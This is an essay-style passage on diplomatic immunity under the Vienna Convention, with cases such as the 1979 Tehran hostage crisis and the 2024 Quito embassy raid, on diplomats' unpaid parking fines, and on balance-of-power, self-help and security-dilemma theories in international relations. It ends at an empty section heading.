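Article 22 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations makes embassy premises inviolable. The host state's police may not search them, or enter them without the consent of the head of the mission. The premises are still part of the host's territory, though people often suppose they are foreign soil. The host also has a special duty to protect them, so its police must keep mobs out.

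Article 29 protects diplomats' persons in much the same way. The host may not arrest or detain them, and must take appropriate steps to prevent attacks on them. However, the International Court of Justice (1980), ruling on the American hostages in Tehran, accepted that police may briefly hold a diplomat they catch committing an assault.

Under Article 31, the host's courts cannot try a diplomat for any crime. They can hear a few kinds of civil case, such as those about a diplomat's private business. In 2022 the UK Supreme Court decided by three votes to two that keeping a domestic worker in modern slavery could count as such a business. Diplomats remain subject to their own country's courts, which may be far from the witnesses and have little interest in the case.

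Immunity belongs to the sending state, and under Article 32 only that state can waive it. If it refuses, the receiving state cannot try the diplomat. In January 1997 Gueorgui Makharadze, a senior Georgian diplomat who had been drinking, caused a crash in Washington that killed a sixteen-year-old girl. Georgia waived his immunity, and he went to prison.

Article 41 requires diplomats to respect the host's laws and stay out of its internal affairs, and forbids them to use the embassy for purposes incompatible with its functions. But immunity prevents the host from enforcing these duties as it usually would.

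Article 9 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations lets the host declare a diplomat *persona non grata*, meaning unwelcome, at any time and without giving a reason. The sending state must then recall the diplomat or end the appointment. If it does not do so within a reasonable time, the host may stop recognising the person as a diplomat, and immunity soon ends. The International Court of Justice explained that the host need not give reasons because spying is hard to prove and hard to distinguish from lawful reporting. The host can therefore expel a diplomat quickly on suspicion alone, but the only penalty this imposes on a guilty diplomat is being sent home.

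### Host and guest

No police force enforces these rules. Yet the international lawyer Eileen Denza, in *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, thinks the treaty may be the most successful that the United Nations has produced in codifying international law. She attributes this partly to good drafting and the long stability of the rules, and partly to reciprocity.

Almost every state hosts foreign diplomats and sends its own abroad. The French police could arrest the Brazilian ambassador in an afternoon, and the Brazilian police could do the same to the French ambassador, without either country needing a powerful army. Exchanging embassies therefore makes even very unequal states similarly vulnerable to each other, rather like people in Hobbes's state of nature.

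States have used their hold over each other's diplomats. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the United States confined Japanese diplomats in a hotel, and Japan confined the American ambassador and his staff in their embassy. The two governments exchanged them the following summer. In peacetime, states usually retaliate by expelling diplomats, and they often match the numbers exactly. In 2018 Britain expelled 23 Russian diplomats over the poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal, and Russia expelled 23 British ones. The United States also expelled 60 Russians, and Russia responded by expelling 60 Americans.

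Diplomatic law forbids the kind of retaliation that states would fear most. If a host country arrests another state's diplomats, that state may close the host's embassy but may not arrest the embassy's staff. The host can therefore expect to lose its embassy, and has to fear worse only if the other government is also willing to break the law.

Australia apparently took that possibility seriously in August 2025. It concluded that Iran had directed arson attacks on Jewish targets in Sydney and Melbourne, and decided to expel the Iranian ambassador. Before announcing the decision, it moved its own diplomats out of Tehran to a third country.

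### The Tehran hostages

On 4 November 1979 militants overran the American embassy in Tehran, angry that the United States had admitted the deposed Shah. The attack took about three hours, and no Iranian police or soldiers tried to stop it. The United States could sue Iran in the International Court of Justice because both countries had accepted a protocol to the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations that gave the court jurisdiction over disputes about the convention. Iran refused to take part in the case.

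The judges found no proof that Iran's government had ordered the attack. Ayatollah Khomeini, the country's religious leader, had urged students to expand their attacks on the United States, but the Court thought this too general to count as an order to seize the embassy. Iran had nevertheless failed in its duty to protect the embassy. The government knew how to do so, because it had rescued the ambassador from an earlier attack in February, and its police had protected the embassy from a large crowd three days before the seizure. When militants occupied the Iraqi consulate in Kermanshah that week, Khomeini told them to leave.

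On 17 November Khomeini decreed that most of the hostages would be held until the United States handed over the Shah and his property. The Court held that from then on the militants were acting for the Iranian state, which increased Iran's responsibility.

Iran argued in letters to the Court that the hostages were a secondary matter in a much larger dispute, which included the CIA's part in the coup of 1953. The Court replied that even if the accusations were true, they would not excuse the seizure, because diplomatic law is a "self-contained régime" with its own remedies for abuse. Iran could have expelled any diplomat it suspected, or broken off relations and closed the embassy, but did neither.

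The Court called these remedies "entirely efficacious", which is too strong. Expulsion cannot undo a coup or compensate anyone for it. But Iran's more urgent fear was that the embassy would organise another coup, and closing the embassy would have dealt with that at once. Taking its staff hostage was a way to pressure Washington, and the Court was right to distinguish this from self-protection.

In May 1980 the judges voted thirteen to two that Iran had violated its obligations, and unanimously ordered it to release the hostages. Iran ignored the order. The United States had meanwhile frozen Iranian assets, worth $12 billion according to E-International Relations, and had attempted a military rescue in which eight American servicemen died. The Court criticised the rescue attempt because it took place while the judges were preparing their decision. Iran freed the last hostages in January 1981,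 after 444 days, under an agreement brokered by Algeria that released much of the frozen money.

### A murder in London and a raid in Quito

On 17 April 1984 someone inside the Libyan embassy in London fired a submachine gun at a demonstration against Muammar Gaddafi. The shots killed a police officer, Yvonne Fletcher, and wounded eleven demonstrators. Police surrounded the building but did not storm it. Libyan forces surrounded the British embassy in Tripoli, and thousands of other Britons lived in Libya. Britain broke off relations and, ten days after the shooting, let everyone in the embassy go home, presumably including the killer. No criminal court has convicted anyone of the murder.

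This is the most troubling result of the Convention, which the British government considered trying to change. It decided against doing so, largely because British diplomats abroad depended on the same protection. But in 1987 Parliament passed an act that lets ministers withdraw a building's embassy status, within the limits of international law.

Britain mentioned that act to Ecuador in 2012, after Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, took refuge in Ecuador's London embassy. Ecuador protested that this was a threat to its embassy. Britain never used the act, and the police waited outside until Ecuador invited them in nearly seven years later.

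Jorge Glas, a former vice-president of Ecuador with two convictions for corruption, had been living in Mexico's embassy in Quito since December 2023 (Reuters, *Mexico tells World Court Ecuador embassy raid was illegal*, 2024). In early April 2024 Ecuador expelled Mexico's ambassador in a separate dispute over remarks by Mexico's president. On 5 April Mexico granted Glas asylum, and hours later Ecuadorian police broke into the embassy and seized him.

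Mexico broke off relations and sued. Ecuador sued in return, accusing Mexico of interfering in its criminal proceedings. That complaint may have some merit, since a Latin American treaty on asylum excludes people convicted of common crimes by ordinary courts. But it is a poor defence of the raid, because Article 22 contains no exception for an embassy that shelters a criminal, and the Court explained in 1980 that a host state must answer abuses by expelling diplomats or breaking off relations.

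The regional response was unusually united. The Organization of American States condemned the raid by 29 votes to one, with only Ecuador against. Ecuador's representative told the International Court of Justice that his country would respect and protect the embassy from then on. Reuters' *World Court rejects Mexico request for measures against Ecuador* (2024) reported that the Court therefore saw no urgency and refused Mexico's request for emergency measures. AméricaEconomía explains that such a promise is legally binding.

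The case was still open in November 2026, according to El Imparcial's *Batalla legal de México vs Ecuador ante la Corte Internacional* (2026). In July, Mexico's foreign secretary said in an interview that relations would not resume until Ecuador had made amends (Sustaita, *Roberto Velasco explica por qué México y Ecuador no pueden retomar relaciones*, 2026). More than two years without an embassy has harmed both countries, even though Mexico did nothing to deserve the raid.

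### Breaches in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 crowds in Kinshasa, angry about the advance of Rwandan-backed rebels in eastern Congo, attacked several embassies, including those of Rwanda, France and the United States. The authorities then banned demonstrations. In July 2026 the European Union condemned an assault by Iranian security forces on two French diplomats in Tehran and demanded that those responsible be held to account, according to *EU condemns Iranian security forces assault on French diplomats, urges accountability* (Abdulhameed, 2026). In October China urged Japan to investigate a Japanese officer's alleged entry into the Chinese embassy in Tokyo (Alzuhairi, 2026, *China calls Tokyo embassy intrusion serious breach of diplomatic protections*).

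Host states have also had reason to complain about foreign embassy staff. In September 2026 Sweden expelled an Iranian embassy official for activity incompatible with the Convention. The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian embassy official in Stockholm expelled from Sweden* links the expulsion to earlier allegations that Iran had used Swedish criminal gangs against Israeli and Jewish targets.

The public record probably understates the number of breaches, because a government may keep quiet to protect its remaining staff or a negotiation. The Yeshiva World's *French Diplomat Attacked And Detained In Tehran By Suspected Iranian Revolutionary Guards*, citing the magazine *Le Point*, reports that French authorities at first chose not to disclose the assault.

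### Unpaid parking tickets

New York's parking tickets are better evidence of everyday restraint than embassy seizures, which are too rare and too different from one another to reveal much about it. In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, Fisman and Miguel (2007) studied United Nations diplomats from 149 countries, about 1,700 people at the start. Until late 2002, the city could ticket diplomats' cars but could not enforce payment. The diplomats worked in the same part of Manhattan and faced the same lack of punishment, so differences in their behaviour should mostly reflect the norms they brought from home.

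The city supplied records of every ticket that went unpaid for at least 100 days between November 1997 and November 2005. By the end of 2002, diplomats had accumulated more than 150,000 of them, with fines totalling over $18 million. Only a few were for expired meters. The most common offence was stopping in a loading zone, typically someone's driveway or business entrance, and 7 per cent were for blocking a fire hydrant.

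Enforcement began in the autumn of 2002. The State Department let the city take away the diplomatic number plates of cars with three or more unpaid tickets, and the city punished 30 countries as a warning to others. Congress also allowed the fines to be deducted from foreign aid, though nobody used this power. Unpaid tickets fell by more than 98 per cent. The average country accumulated about 978 in the five years before enforcement and about 11 in the three years after.

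| Country | Unpaid tickets per diplomat per year, before | After | Corruption index, 1998 (higher is more corrupt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 249.4 | 0.15 | −1.07 |
| Egypt | 141.4 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Bulgaria | 119.0 | 1.64 | 0.50 |
| Nigeria | 59.4 | 0.44 | 1.01 |
| Italy | 14.8 | 0.80 | −1.00 |
| Russia | 2.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Ecuador | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| United Kingdom | 0.0 | 0.01 | −2.33 |
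| Norway | 0.0 | 0.00 | −2.35 |

Diplomats from countries that experts and investors rated as more corrupt tended to leave more parking tickets unpaid. Fisman and Miguel estimate that moving from Nigeria's level of corruption to Norway's is associated with about 80 per cent fewer unpaid tickets. The association remains when they control for national income, region, officials' pay and the number of cars at each mission. It also holds for tickets issued late at night and far from the United Nations, when diplomats were unlikely to be on official business.

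But the simple correlation between corruption and tickets per diplomat is only about 0.18. Kuwait, the worst offender by far, was less corrupt than average, while Ecuador and Colombia were more corrupt and had no unpaid tickets. Corruption at home helps predict how diplomats behave, but it leaves most of the variation between countries unexplained.

A simple economic theory of crime predicts that everyone will park wherever they like if there is no penalty. Yet diplomats in New York from about twenty countries left no unpaid tickets, although a few of those countries, such as Turkey, had many violations and paid the fines. Fear of trouble at home does not seem to be the main explanation. A search of 504 European news outlets found only 25 stories on the subject over the whole period, and diplomats who broke the rules early in their posting did not leave the city sooner. Fisman and Miguel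 acknowledge that this evidence is not conclusive, since diplomats might be avoiding scandals by behaving well.

This restraint also weakened with time. The longer diplomats stayed in New York, the more unpaid tickets they collected. The proportional increase was fastest among those from the least corrupt countries, although they started from a very low level. They seem to have learned that they would face no penalty.

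The study shows that people can keep a rule without penalties, but they do so unevenly, and less reliably as they discover that there are none. It also shows how small an effective penalty can be, since the city only took away number plates. It did not arrest or try anyone, and immunity remained intact.

### Fear of retaliation, or habit?

The New York parking study examines how diplomats in the city behave. It provides no evidence on whether host states would leave foreign diplomats alone if they had nothing to fear, which is the harder test for international order.

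Reciprocity explains the matched expulsions well, and probably much of Britain's caution in 1984. It explains the Tehran seizure less well, since Iran endorsed the seizure even though it had its own diplomats in the United States. The new government may have cared little about officials inherited from the Shah, or may have doubted that the United States would harm them. If so, its doubt was justified. The United States expelled Iran's diplomats but did not imprison them, although it had every opportunity and a strong motive. Its respect for immunity made the threat of retaliation in kind less credible.

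Hosts probably respect immunity on most days out of habit and professional training. A police officer who stops at an embassy gate is following instructions and is unlikely to be thinking about colleagues abroad. Foreign ministries write those instructions, and their staff expect to serve in embassies themselves. This gives them a personal interest in immunity as well as a professional one, so habit is hard to separate from self-interest. The best test would be to look at hosts that have no diplomats to protect in the guest's country because they have no embassy there. If they treat their guests as well as other hosts do, fear of direct retaliation cannot be the main reason for respecting immunity, though they might still worry about what third countries would think.

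Leaders can override habit. The police who entered Mexico's embassy in Quito were acting on orders, and Khomeini's decree made the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran state policy. Habit sustains the rule when no leader wants to break it, but fear of the consequences matters more when one does.

### Weak states and strong ones

The Convention gives a diplomat from Nicaragua the same rights as one from the United States. During the American invasion of Panama in December 1989, American soldiers searched the residence of Nicaragua's ambassador there. President George Bush admitted the search was a mistake. Nicaragua expelled 20 American diplomats, but the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution criticising the search.

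China had more success in 1999, after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The United States said it had chosen the target from faulty maps. It apologised and paid $28 million for the building and $4.5 million to the victims. The bombing was far worse than the search, which partly explains the difference, but the United States also needed China's cooperation much more than Nicaragua's.

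Power also affects whether states waive immunity. Georgia depended on American aid when it waived Makharadze's immunity, and American politicians had called for cutting that aid if Georgia refused. In 2019 Anne Sacoolas, the wife of an American official at an air base in England, was driving on the wrong side of the road when she hit and killed a nineteen-year-old motorcyclist, Harry Dunn. The United States refused Britain's request for a waiver. Sacoolas eventually pleaded guilty by video link from America and received a suspended sentence.

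Immunity ordinarily protects a weak state's envoy from arrest about as well as a strong state's, but it helps the weak state much less after a breach. The weak state's best protection may be that powerful countries have so many of their own diplomats abroad. The United States has embassies in most of the world's capitals, many of them in countries that could never defeat it in a war but whose police could enter the embassy in minutes.

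## The balance of power as a source of order

A weak state's hold over foreign diplomats can't stop an invading army. Writers on international relations have more often looked to the balance of power for protection against conquest. In *The Balance of Power and International Order*, a chapter of *The Anarchical Society*, Bull uses Vattel's definition of a balance as a state of affairs in which no power is preponderant and able to lay down the law to the others.

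*Balancing* is a state's policy of arming itself, or allying with others, to keep any one power from becoming dominant. Balancing can fail, and a balance can exist without anyone having aimed at it. Politicians also use "balance of power" more loosely. In 2002 the American government said it wanted "a balance of power that favors human freedom". Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, point out that this described a world in which the United States was dominant, which is nearly the opposite of what Vattel meant.

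A balance does not always require equality. Little (2007), in *The Balance of Power in International Relations*, explains that for Bull a balance between two great powers requires rough equality, but that among several even "gross inequalities" need not let the strongest dominate, because the others can combine. Suppose four powers have strengths of 40, 25, 20 and 15. The strongest can defeat any of the others alone, but together they have 60. If the two weakest stay out, however, the strongest faces only 25.

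### Shared aim or unintended result

Bull distinguished between fortuitous and contrived balances. A fortuitous balance arises when two powers each try to dominate and neither has yet succeeded. Bull called it "a moment of deadlock in a struggle to death", and did not expect it to last. He also denied that states inevitably tend towards a balance, since rulers often have domestic reasons not to seek as much power as they can. A contrived balance exists because at least one side tries to maintain it. In its fullest form it is an institution in which states restrain themselves as well as their rivals.

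The classic evidence that states have shared this aim comes from the Peace of Utrecht. When Charles II of Spain died childless in 1700, he left his whole empire to Philip of Anjou, a grandson of Louis XIV of France. Britain, the Dutch Republic and Austria fought for more than a decade, partly to prevent France and Spain from becoming a single power. In Article 2 of the treaty they signed on 13 July 1713, Britain and Spain declared that peace in Europe depended on preserving the balance of power, and that the French and Spanish crowns must therefore never unite. Philip kept Spain and its colonies but gave up his claim to the French throne, and the French princes gave up their claims to the Spanish throne.

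This was a large concession, because European rulers owed most of their territory to inheritance, and the treaty put the balance above the ordinary rules of succession. But the legal historian Randall Lesaffer, writing in Oxford University Press' *The peace of Utrecht and the balance of power* (2014), notes that later eighteenth-century treaties seldom mentioned the balance, and then almost always in connection with a succession. What governments did afterwards is better evidence. France and Britain cooperated to uphold the settlement until 1740. When Philip tried to recover Spain's Italian lands, France went to war against him in 1719, although he was the French king's uncle. (The regent who governed France also had a private motive, since Philip's renunciation made the regent next in line for the throne.)

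Bull argued that the balance of power has supported order in three ways. Across the system, it has prevented any conqueror from turning the society of states into an empire. In particular regions, local balances have protected some small states from stronger neighbours. Belgium, for example, owed much of its security in the nineteenth century to Britain's refusal to let any great power control it. Finally, the balance has created the conditions in which diplomacy, international law and the other institutions can work.

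Waltz thought that balances form whether or not anyone wants them, as long as most states are trying to survive. When one state becomes much stronger than the rest, the others have reason to fear it, however friendly it seems. They arm, copy its more effective methods, or join the weaker side, where they are safer and their help counts for more. The result is a balance, even if each would have preferred to dominate. Randall Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) quotes Waltz's claim that excessive power in one state or coalition "elicits the opposition of others", but stresses *bandwagoning*, in which states join the stronger side, often for a share of the gains.

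On Waltz's account, balances should recur wherever independent states want to survive. On Bull's, they are much less likely where states don't share the idea of maintaining a balance. The two accounts are hard to test against each other using European history, because European states feared for their survival and shared that idea at the same time.

### The coalitions against Napoleon

Historians usually count seven coalitions against revolutionary and Napoleonic France between 1792 and 1815. The first five failed, largely because the other powers did not all fight at once. In 1805 Prussia stayed neutral while Napoleon defeated Austria and Russia at Austerlitz. The next year Austria stayed out while he crushed Prussia. Russia made peace in 1807 and became his ally. In 1809 Austria fought with little effective help and lost. Some smaller states joined him for gain, including Bavaria, whose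 ruler received territory and the title of king.

By 1810 Napoleon had annexed or controlled much of western Europe and married the Austrian emperor's daughter. The American Interest's *The Emerging Overbalance of Power* (2014) says he met resistance because his rule, whatever its benefits, was not voluntary. But his most powerful neighbours were slow to resist. Austria and Prussia supplied troops for his invasion of Russia in 1812.

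Napoleon lost most of his army in Russia in 1812. Prussia changed sides early in 1813, Austria in August and Bavaria in October. Later that October, the allies defeated him at Leipzig with nearly twice as many men. In March 1814 Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field and not to make a separate peace. The allies entered Paris that month, and defeated Napoleon again after his return in 1815.

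Balancing saved the European system, but its timing fits poorly with Waltz's theory. Napoleon had the most allies when he was strongest and the most enemies after he had lost an army. A defender of Waltz can answer that Austria and Prussia had obeyed Napoleon only under duress and turned on him at the first good opportunity. That is fair, but it means balancing worked only after Napoleon had made the disastrous mistake of invading Russia, and his dominance might have lasted much longer if he had not.

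Bull's account better explains how the victors behaved. They could have broken up France, but they left it with roughly its prewar borders and soon admitted it to their councils. They had also learned from their earlier disunity. According to EHNE, they wanted to ensure that no one could again reduce a major power to a vassal, as Napoleon had done to Prussia and Austria.

### The partitions of Poland

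In 1771 Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, and Austria threatened to fight if Russia kept its conquests on the Danube. Frederick II of Prussia, Russia's ally, did not want to be drawn in. He favoured a settlement in which Russia would take Polish land instead, and Prussia and Austria would take some too. Diplomats called this *compensation*. *The "Balance of Power" System* (Schroeder, 1975) describes the principle as whenever one state gains territory, the others gain similarly.

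In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria took almost a third of Poland's territory. Their shares differed in size, but each government thought its own acceptable. Austria received the most people, while Prussia received a smaller area that joined two of its main provinces. The bargain avoided a war between Austria and Russia and kept any of the three from becoming much more powerful than the others.

Poland was an easy victim because it had a small army and a parliament in which a single deputy could block any law. In 1791 it adopted a constitution that abolished this veto. A stronger Poland might have made the region more stable, but Russia invaded in 1792 to restore the old system. Prussia, which had promised in 1790 to defend Poland, refused to help and took a share in the second partition of 1793. After a Polish uprising, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided what was left in 1795, and later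 agreed to suppress the kingdom's name.

The balance survived by Vattel's definition, because none of the three powers could lay down the law to the other two, but together they could dictate to Poland. A balance among great powers protects a small state between them when each would rather keep the others out than take a share, but it offers little protection when they can agree on how to divide the country. Compensation gives each of them a reason to join in, since a power that refuses on principle falls behind the others.

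The partitions were also a poor way of preserving the wider balance. Prussia and Austria watched each other in Poland while they were supposed to be fighting France together, and in 1795 Prussia left the war. Their rivalry over Polish land helped France become the much greater danger they faced ten years later.

### A test outside Europe

Theorists developed the idea of the balance mainly from European history, so European cases cannot show whether the theory holds elsewhere. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) therefore examines other international systems, covering more than two thousand years. The companion book by Kaufman and colleagues contains eight studies of seven systems, and two of the studies are about Rome.

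They counted a system as balanced if it had two or more leading powers, none of which dominated it, and as mainly hierarchical if one state came to dominate most of it politically and militarily, even if a few neighbours remained independent. An action counted as balancing only if it was aimed at checking a state that might dominate the whole system. A king who allied with the rising power against a local enemy was bandwagoning. They looked for balancing behaviour as well as balanced outcomes, so that failed attempts could also count as evidence for the theory.

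| System | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East | 900–600 BC | Assyria conquered most of the region, then fell to the Babylonians and Medes |
| Greece and Persia | Fifth century BC | Greek cities stopped Persia's expansion into mainland Greece |
| Mediterranean | From about 200 BC | Rome defeated the other great powers one after another |
| India | About 600–232 BC | Magadha grew into the Maurya Empire |
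| China | To 221 BC | Qin conquered all its rivals |
| The Americas | 1400–1800 | Aztecs and Incas built regional empires, which Spain conquered |
| East Asia | 1300–1900 | China was usually dominant, but Korea, Japan and Vietnam survived as states |

In six of the seven systems, one power dominated all or much of the region for a substantial time. Kaufman and colleagues conclude that much conventional wisdom about the balance "does not survive contact with non-European evidence". The table somewhat understates how well balancing worked, because it omits long periods of rivalry, such as the centuries in which Chinese states held one another off before Qin won. But anyone who treats balance as the normal result everywhere has to explain why dominance was so common.

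Free-riding was one reason balancing failed. Stopping a conqueror benefits every state, including those that contribute nothing, so each is tempted to let others do the fighting. The kingdom of Qi, in eastern China, mostly stood aside while Qin destroyed the other states. Qi was the last to fall, in 221 BC, and surrendered almost without a fight. Qin made cooperation harder by offering its rivals separate deals and bribing their ministers.

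States also had poor information about which power would become most dangerous. Around 201 BC, Rhodes and Pergamum asked Rome for help against Philip V of Macedon, who was a much closer threat than Rome. Rome defeated Philip, then the Seleucid king Antiochus III, and eventually ruled the Greek world. Rhodes and Pergamum had reason to fear Macedon, but by balancing against it they helped a more dangerous power to rise.

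The third cause was the conqueror's ability to absorb the territory it took. If a new province costs more to hold than it yields, expansion eventually weakens the conqueror. Assyria in the eighth century BC turned many defeated kingdoms into provinces under its own governors and put their soldiers in its army. Each victory could then help pay for the next. Rivals could try to copy these methods, but nobles and officials who stood to lose from the reforms often resisted.

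These causes also help explain Europe's better record. Napoleon drew many soldiers from conquered and allied countries, but he could not pacify Spain, and two of his strongest enemies, Britain and Russia, were at the edges of the system and hard to reach. Kaufman and colleagues report the historian Ludwig Dehio's similar argument that new powers from outside the core repeatedly rescued the European balance. If Dehio was right, Europe's long record of independence owed a good deal to geography as well as to balancing.

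### How balance theorists reply

Some versions of the theory apply only to states that share land borders, with no distant sea power to intervene. Kaufman and colleagues answer that most of the systems they studied fit this description most of the time, so their evidence still counts against these versions.

Waltz argued in 2000 that a disrupted balance will one day return, though his theory cannot predict when. Assyria's collapse fits this claim, but Rome's centuries of dominance over the Mediterranean fit it badly. Because the prediction has no time limit, almost no period of dominance could count against it.

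A more promising reply is to weaken the theory. Daniel Nexon, in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009), thinks realists might save a version which holds that concentrated power gives states reasons to resist, but doesn't predict that resistance will succeed. The historical cases support this version fairly well, but it no longer implies that the balance of power will produce order.

Bull's followers can use the same evidence to support his view. Bull accepted the historian Herbert Butterfield's view that the ancient world had no conception of a balance of power. If so, he would have expected frequent conquest, and Little cites these studies as powerful evidence that systems without an institution of balance tend towards hierarchy. But some ancient rulers apparently did have the idea. Hume pointed to Hiero of Syracuse, an ally of Rome who helped Carthage in the third century BC so that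 Rome would not become irresistible. One king's policy did not amount to an institution, but his example suggests that understanding the balance is not enough to preserve it.

After the Cold War, no great power formed a military alliance against the United States, which again raised the question of whether states balance against the strongest power. According to a review of *Restraining Great Powers* (2020), T. V. Paul had proposed in the mid-2000s that states were using "soft balancing", obstructing American policy instead of opposing it by force. A common example is the resistance of France, Germany and Russia to the Iraq war at the Security Council. Critics reply that this is ordinary diplomatic friction under a new name. They have the better case, since the resistance did not stop the invasion or much reduce American power. China's long military build-up is closer to what Waltz predicted.

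### Balance and rules

Oppenheim wrote in 1905 that international law could exist only if there was a balance of power, since otherwise an overpowerful state would ignore it. Hurrell argues similarly in his foreword to Bull's book that without a balance and stable understandings among the major powers, law, international organisations and shared values would be "so many castles in the air".

The years after 1991 do not fit the strongest form of this claim. The United States had no equal, yet states founded the World Trade Organization and the International Criminal Court. Bull's followers can reply that being the strongest state is different from being able to dictate to all the others. Little quotes Barry Buzan's judgement that the United States was "nowhere near powerful enough" to rule out balancing by other great powers. Other states could therefore still say no to the United States,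 and often did. They founded the court, for example, despite American opposition.

A balance in turn depends on rules. Allies have to trust one another's promises, as they did in 1814 and had often failed to do before. They also have to broadly agree on what counts as a threat, or every royal marriage could be a reason for war. Vattel recommended alliances against a power that was growing too strong, but he denied that growth alone gave its neighbours a right to attack. Balance and rules are therefore not really alternatives, although the three powers that divided Poland kept a balance by breaking the rule of stable possession.

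East Asia had rules without a balance of power. Korea and Vietnam acknowledged China's higher rank and sent tribute, and China mostly let them govern themselves. In his study of East Asia in the companion volume, David Kang attributes the system's stability partly to trade and Chinese identity as well as to Chinese power. These rules gave weaker states limited protection. In 1407 China's Ming dynasty annexed Vietnam, and no coalition came to help. The Vietnamese rebelled and made the occupation so hard to sustain that the Ming withdrew twenty years after the annexation. Vietnam then resumed sending tribute.

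## Self-help and the security dilemma

Waltz's claim that balances form whether or not anyone wants them is part of a larger theory he set out in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Bull's rules and institutions have almost no place in it. Waltz thought he could explain the main patterns of international politics without asking whether states regard themselves as a society. John Mearsheimer, another American realist, argued more bluntly in the 1990s that international institutions mostly reflect the interests of the strongest states and have little influence of their own.

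### Waltz's structure

Waltz describes a political system by how its parts are arranged, and he asks first whether anyone in it is entitled to command. He calls the ordering principle within a country hierarchy, because someone there is entitled to command, and the ordering principle among states anarchy, because no one is.

Waltz then asks whether the parts of a system do different jobs. Within a country they do, and its courts, tax offices and army rely on one another. States all do much the same things. Each makes laws, raises taxes and defends itself, though some do so far better than others. Waltz thinks anarchy keeps them alike. Bavaria can leave its defence to the German government, but a sovereign state that left its defence to a neighbour would be at that neighbour's mercy.

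The remaining part of the structure is the distribution of capabilities, such as population, wealth and military strength. As long as there are several sovereign states, only this part changes, as it did when the Second World War reduced the number of great powers from several to two.

The result is self-help, meaning that each state has to rely on its own means for security because nobody else is bound to provide it. Waltz assumes only that states want to survive and that any of them might use force, not that they are aggressive. In 2000 he wrote that nuclear weapons decisively alter how some states protect themselves, but that international politics remains a self-help arena.

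Waltz compares states with firms instead of persons. A market forms without design as firms try to make money, and those that charge too much or waste their materials then lose money, even if their owners know no economics. Successful methods spread because other firms copy them or fail. Waltz saw something similar after Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1871, when other powers copied its general staff. Bull's objection that states are very unlike persons does not apply to this argument, which assumes only competition and a wish to survive.

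The comparison with firms also has weaknesses, which Waltz noticed. Firms compete under a government that stops them from using violence against each other. They also often go bankrupt, whereas states seldom disappear, so competition can't have weeded out many badly run states. Waltz could answer that losing a war or a province is enough to teach a state. That is plausible for great powers but less so for Costa Rica, which abolished its army in 1948 and has survived without one.

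Textbooks often trace this view of anarchy back to Thucydides and Hobbes. Korvela (2018), in *Farewell to Anarchy*, finds that the term "international anarchy" first appeared around 1916 and became central to the subject only in the 1980s. Even Morgenthau hardly used the word. Korvela also denies that Hobbes had the idea. This goes too far, because Hobbes expressed the idea without the phrase when he compared kings to gladiators.

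### How much power is enough?

In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), Mearsheimer starts from five assumptions:

1. Great powers are the main actors, and they have no government over them.
2. All of them have some ability to attack.
3. None can be certain what the others intend. A guide from Oxford University Press points out that one state's defensive doctrine can look like an offensive threat to another.
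4. Each wants above all to survive.
5. Each is rational, and considers how the others will respond.

None of these makes a state aggressive. But a state with an armed neighbour whose intentions it cannot know has reason to be afraid, because no higher authority will come to its aid if the neighbour attacks. It is safest when it is so strong that no one would dare attack it. Since it cannot tell how strong its rivals will be in twenty years, it cannot tell how much power will be enough, so it should take more whenever the likely gain exceeds the risk. Mearsheimer concludes that great powers seek *hegemony*, or dominance. Oceans make it nearly impossible to dominate the whole world, so in practice great powers aim to dominate their own region and keep others from dominating theirs. In his view, only the United States has managed this in modern times. Gowan points out in *A Calculus of Power*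 that, on this view, a great power that does not pursue hegemony puts its own survival at risk.

Defensive realists start from much the same assumptions but reject this conclusion. The National Interest's *The Best Defense* says they believe that states "satisfice", seeking power only until they feel reasonably secure. Taliaferro's *Security Seeking under Anarchy* says they think anarchy rewards expansion only under certain conditions. Expansion also frightens other states into resisting. Germany twice tried to dominate Europe in the twentieth century and Japan once tried to dominate East Asia, and all three attempts ended in disaster.

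Mearsheimer replies that aggression often pays, and cites a count in which the side that attacked first won 39 of 63 wars between 1815 and 1980. But winning a war is much easier than dominating a region. By his own account, only one state has dominated its region, and it was an ocean away from its strongest rivals. The defensive realists have the better argument here. Snyder, in *Mearsheimer's World*, called the theory a major advance but objected that it neglects institutions and domestic politics.

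Mearsheimer still holds his view as firmly as before, and in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026) he applies it to the past 226 years of great-power competition. A summary of the same title in India's World quotes him as writing that "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete". Yet in *War and International Politics*, he attributes war mainly to the nature of politics, which he considers fundamentally conflictual. If he is right about that, anarchy explains less than his earlier theory implied, because there is politics inside countries too.

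### Fear without greed

Two states that each want only to be left alone can still become enemies. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the *security dilemma* in 1950. People who fear attack acquire power to protect themselves, which makes their neighbours less safe. The neighbours then do the same, and everyone has more to fear. Butterfield described the same problem at about the same time and added a psychological reason. A government that knows it means no harm finds it hard to believe that anyone could fear it, so when its neighbour arms, it suspects the neighbour of planning an attack.

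Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, takes an example from the US Senate's 1949 hearings on the NATO treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with a senator that no nation need fear the treaty unless it was planning aggression, and said that any nation that objected should remember the Bible's warning that the guilty flee when no one pursues them. By this reasoning, a Soviet objection could only be evidence of guilt.

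Jervis defines the security dilemma as a situation in which many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. Inside a country, people can often protect themselves without threatening others, for example by putting bars on their windows. Before 1914, however, Britain needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy able to do that could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies. The foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let Germany conquer Britain, whereas no naval victory would bring the British nearer to Berlin. He was right about Berlin, but he overlooked the threat that the British fleet posed to Germany's trade and colonies.

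### The stag hunt

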